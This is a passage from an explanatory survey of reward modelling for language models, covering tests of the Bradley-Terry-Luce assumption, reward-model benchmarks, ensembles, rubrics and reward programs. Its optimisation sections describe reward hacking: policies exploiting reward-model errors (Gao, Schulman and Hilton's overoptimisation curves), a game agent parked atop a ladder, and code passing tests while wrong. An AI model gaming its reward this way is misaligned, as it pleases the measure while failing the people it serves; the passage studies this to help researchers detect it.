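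*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests the condition on language models' choices, including choices in moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Every combination of model and dataset violated the condition significantly (p < 0.01), so random errors around a single ranking can't explain the choices. The test didn't involve people, but it is relevant to reward models because language models now supply many of the labels, as they did for Liu and colleagues.

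People's choices can form cycles too, when they decide different comparisons on different grounds. Suppose three hotel rooms cost £60, £65 and £70, and each is a little quieter than the one before. The woman may think £5 too little to matter and choose the quieter room when two prices are that close. But the first and third rooms differ by £10, and she may choose the cheaper of those two.

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, developed a formal test of whether a set of comparisons fits the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. Researchers had paid far more attention to estimating the model's rewards than to checking whether it holds. It is known to fail, for example, because of home advantage in sport, which resembles a habit of choosing the first option on a screen. With n items and k comparisons for each pair, the smallest departure from the model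 that the test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), so quadrupling the comparisons per pair halves it. Makur and Singh also prove that a departure of order 1/√n can be enough to make the model's ranking differ from a ranking by average success.

Their test requires a network of comparisons in which the same items meet several opponents. Preference data for language models often has only two answers per question. The formula then always fits any one question, because if people prefer the first answer with probability p, rewards of ln(p/(1 − p)) and 0 reproduce p exactly. The assumption matters when the reward model ranks a third answer that nobody compared with the first two, and nobody can use the original data to check whether it holds there.

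Feedback may also depend on a state of mind that the learner never sees. In *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2025) give the example of a reader whose reactions change from happy to frustrated partway through a text. Their algorithms can learn from such a reader, with regret that grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. This account of feedback is more realistic, but it needs realizability for both the reward function and the rule linking the text so far to the reader's state, meaning that each must belong to its own known class.

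### Accuracy on current benchmarks

The first widely used test, *RewardBench* (2024), gives a reward model a question with a better and a worse answer and checks which one gets the higher reward. Guessing would score 50%, and several open models soon scored above 90%. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open models and found that a rise in score from about 80% to over 90% didn't consistently bring better results on other tests. Of the top 20, 16 had the same base model or very similar training data.

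Malik and colleagues made the task harder. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model must pick the only good answer out of four, so guessing is right 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users. The final score is the average of the scores in six domains.

The best model in Malik and colleagues' results, an 8-billion-parameter model from Liu and colleagues' series, scored 84.1% overall. It scored 98.4% at recognising answers that stay on topic and 96.7% on safety. On precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, it scored 66.3%, so it chose an answer that broke the instruction about one time in three.

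One domain uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Every right answer should get a higher reward than every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the differences among the right answers. In the terms used earlier, it tests whether a reward model can accept several actions. The leading model scored 81.2% on this domain. Bradley–Terry training doesn't teach this ability directly, because every training pair has a winner.

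The table shows results that Chen and colleagues compiled in 2026, including two other benchmarks. RM-Bench tests whether polished style misleads a reward model, and JudgeBench mainly tests factual and logical correctness.

| System | How it judges | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Trained reward model | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Language model asked to judge | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
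| Auto-Rubric | Language model with written rubrics | 82.3 | 88.1 | 80.9 |
| OpenRubrics | Smaller model trained to use rubrics | 67.3 | 80.6 | 44.4 |
| Skill-RM | Qwen3.5-27B with a library of criteria and tools | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |

A model that scores high on one test can still have a serious weakness. Chen and colleagues also report results on a benchmark where the judge ranks several answers by how well they follow instructions. They measure success by Kendall correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 on average for a random one. The 8B model in the first row averages 0.13, which means it puts about 57% of pairs in the right order. Skill-RM averages 0.52, or about 76% of pairs.

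Picking the best of many answers is also harder than choosing between two. In *RM-OPD* (2026), one judge with 7 billion parameters chose the better of two answers 82.2% of the time but picked the best of several only 69.0% of the time. If errors were independent, a judge with 82.2% accuracy on pairs would rank the best answer above all three others in a set of four 56% of the time, and above all fifteen others in a set of sixteen only 5% of the time. Errors aren't independent in practice, so accuracy should fall more slowly than this as answers are added.

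Some of the errors come from a consistent bias. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that a reward model does well on RM-Bench only if it scores substance above style. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), an earlier 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 42.1% on the hardest comparisons, worse than chance. The best model in the newer series, trained on a larger set of pairs, scored 93.5%. Better data can evidently correct a bias once a benchmark has exposed it.

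All these accuracies are averages over fixed collections of questions. They are closer to the two-phase guarantees than to mistake bounds, and they provide little information about accuracy on answers unlike those in the collections.

### Optimising against a reward model

As a language model trains to get higher rewards from a reward model, it produces answers that are less and less like those in the reward model's training data. A mistake bound would still hold for these answers, but only while someone corrects the learner. The reward model usually stays fixed while the language model trains, so nobody corrects it when it starts to reward bad answers.

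Simply choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward already favours answers that the reward model overestimates. Suppose all the answers to a question are equally good, and the model's estimates differ from the truth by independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 16 estimates is on average 1.8 too high, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.2 too high. Choosing from more answers then raises the estimated reward without improving the answer. If the answers differ in quality, selection also finds better ones, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

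Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the balance in work first released in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of a human, trained smaller ones on its judgements, and then optimised answers against the smaller ones. The smaller model's reward kept rising, while the large model's reward rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the large model's reward followed the formula

d(α − βd),

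where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the language model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The true improvement peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning they found a similar curve, with log d in place of the d inside the brackets. The human in these experiments was itself a network, so the curves don't include human error or disagreement.

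Malik and colleagues used real benchmarks to compare two uses of reward models, picking the best of several answers and reinforcement learning. Across 113 reward models, the score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers the models picked out of 16. They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning on one language model. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to averages close to 60.3.

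But some reward models with much higher scores did badly. Results dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different base model than the language model in training, or had learned from different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a leading reward model instead of using the model. Their finding fits the condition on the order of tasks, since a reward model's accuracy on one set of texts doesn't guarantee its accuracy on the texts a particular language model will produce.

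Van Roy (2025), in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, describes an older failure from a video game in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Researchers fitted a reward function to people's choices between short clips of play. People presumably preferred clips in which the player was getting closer to the key, and the fitted reward function treated the top of the ladder as valuable in itself. The trained player climbed to the top and stayed there. This is the same confusion of means and ends as in the holiday example, where the learner kept the woman in the airport queue.

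Van Roy describes a proposed fix that adds the value of the situation at the end of each clip to the rewards within the clip. The model can then attribute a preference for the ladder to what the ladder leads to. Another option is to keep collecting feedback as behaviour changes. Kausik and colleagues discuss a version in which developers release a model, gather a batch of users' judgements and train again. This restores some of the feedback that a mistake bound requires, although users may see many bad answers between batches.

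### Ensembles reweighted for a user

Some systems do work with a short list of candidates. One way to get such a list is to train a network with several final layers, or heads, that each give their own reward. The heads all fit the training data but can differ on new answers. HyRe, which Yoonho Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a small set of labelled examples to reweight the heads for a particular user or purpose. Heads that predict the labels better get more weight. The procedure is close to the Bayesian update for noisy comparisons.

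The candidates here are the heads. With 100 heads, log₂ N is about 6.6, so if one head were exactly right and the user corrected every error, the halving algorithm would make at most six mistakes. The evidence for HyRe is experimental instead. With five comparisons from each of 18 sets of test data, the reweighted network was more accurate than the best earlier reward model of its size. That result doesn't require any head to be right, because a weighted average of heads can be more accurate than every head in it.

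Five comparisons are also too few to establish that a head is right. If a user answered at random, each head would match all five answers with probability 1/32, so about three heads out of 100 would fit by chance. After 20 comparisons, the chance that any of the 100 would fit random answers falls to about one in 10,000. A head that fitted 20 real answers would be a serious candidate, though it might still fail on other kinds of question.

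All the heads also share the same training data and lower layers. If those layers don't represent something that matters to the user, reweighting the heads can't add it.

### Written principles and rubrics

A designer can also write down what makes an answer good. In Constitutional AI, as Van Roy describes it, people choose principles and a language model judges how well behaviour follows them. A rubric does the same for a narrower task, with criteria such as "mentions the side effects" for a medical question. The judge scores the answer on each criterion, and a rule combines the scores into one reward.

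For a rubric with 20 criteria, the candidates are the possible ways of combining the criteria, not the criteria themselves, because all of the criteria can apply at once. If each criterion either counts or doesn't, there are 2²⁰ candidates, or about a million, and the halving algorithm would make at most 20 mistakes. Designers rarely search this set by elimination. They fix the combination rule in advance, adjust it by experiment or leave it to the judge.

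Even if every criterion in a rubric is sensible, the rule for turning rubric judgements into rewards still matters a great deal. *MatrixReward* (2026) compares such rules for training a language model. The trained model averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks of open-ended writing and conversation when the paper's method compared answers with one another, and 57.9 when it scored each answer separately.

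Chen and colleagues leave much of this choice to the judge, which picks items to consult from a library for each question. The library contains general criteria, checklists, programs that check answers and rules for resolving conflicts. They assembled it with a language model's help and froze it before the tests. Pasting extra material into the judge's instructions lowered its average score on the three benchmarks from 83.9 to 81.0, while organised access to the library raised it to 86.2. Adding material specific to each question, such as a reference answer, raised it further to 89.1.

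These experiments measure accuracy, not realizability. A wrong verdict may mean that the library lacks the criterion that mattered, or that the judge misapplied it. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) partly separates these explanations by sorting a rubric-based judge's failures into several kinds of faulty rubric and a category for other causes. A fuller test would check whether any combination of the available criteria, applied correctly, gives the right verdict in every case. If none does, choosing better among the combinations can't remove every error.

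### Reward programs

For some tasks, a short program can serve as the reward function. Liu and colleagues explain that developers now often train language models on mathematics with a program that compares the final answer with the known one, and on coding with a program that runs tests. Here the designer supplies only one candidate, so the system has nothing to choose. The target may still differ from the program, since code can pass every test and be wrong in a case the tests don't cover. Liu and colleagues train reward models because they think simple rules often can't capture complex human preferences.

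A language model can also write the programs. In Eureka, a 2023 system for simulated robots, GPT-4 proposed a batch of reward programs for a task such as opening a drawer. The system trained a robot with each program, measured the robot's performance, and gave GPT-4 the results so it could write a better batch. The final programs outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

The candidate set consists of the programs that the language model writes, and it grows with each round. The system chooses among them by trying them out. It doesn't need human corrections because the researchers already have a separate measure of success, such as whether the drawer is open. The programs only have to make learning easier, for instance by rewarding the robot for moving its hand towards the handle, so none of them has to equal the target. The woman's hotel bookings have no such measure,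 and the assistant would have to ask her how each stay went.
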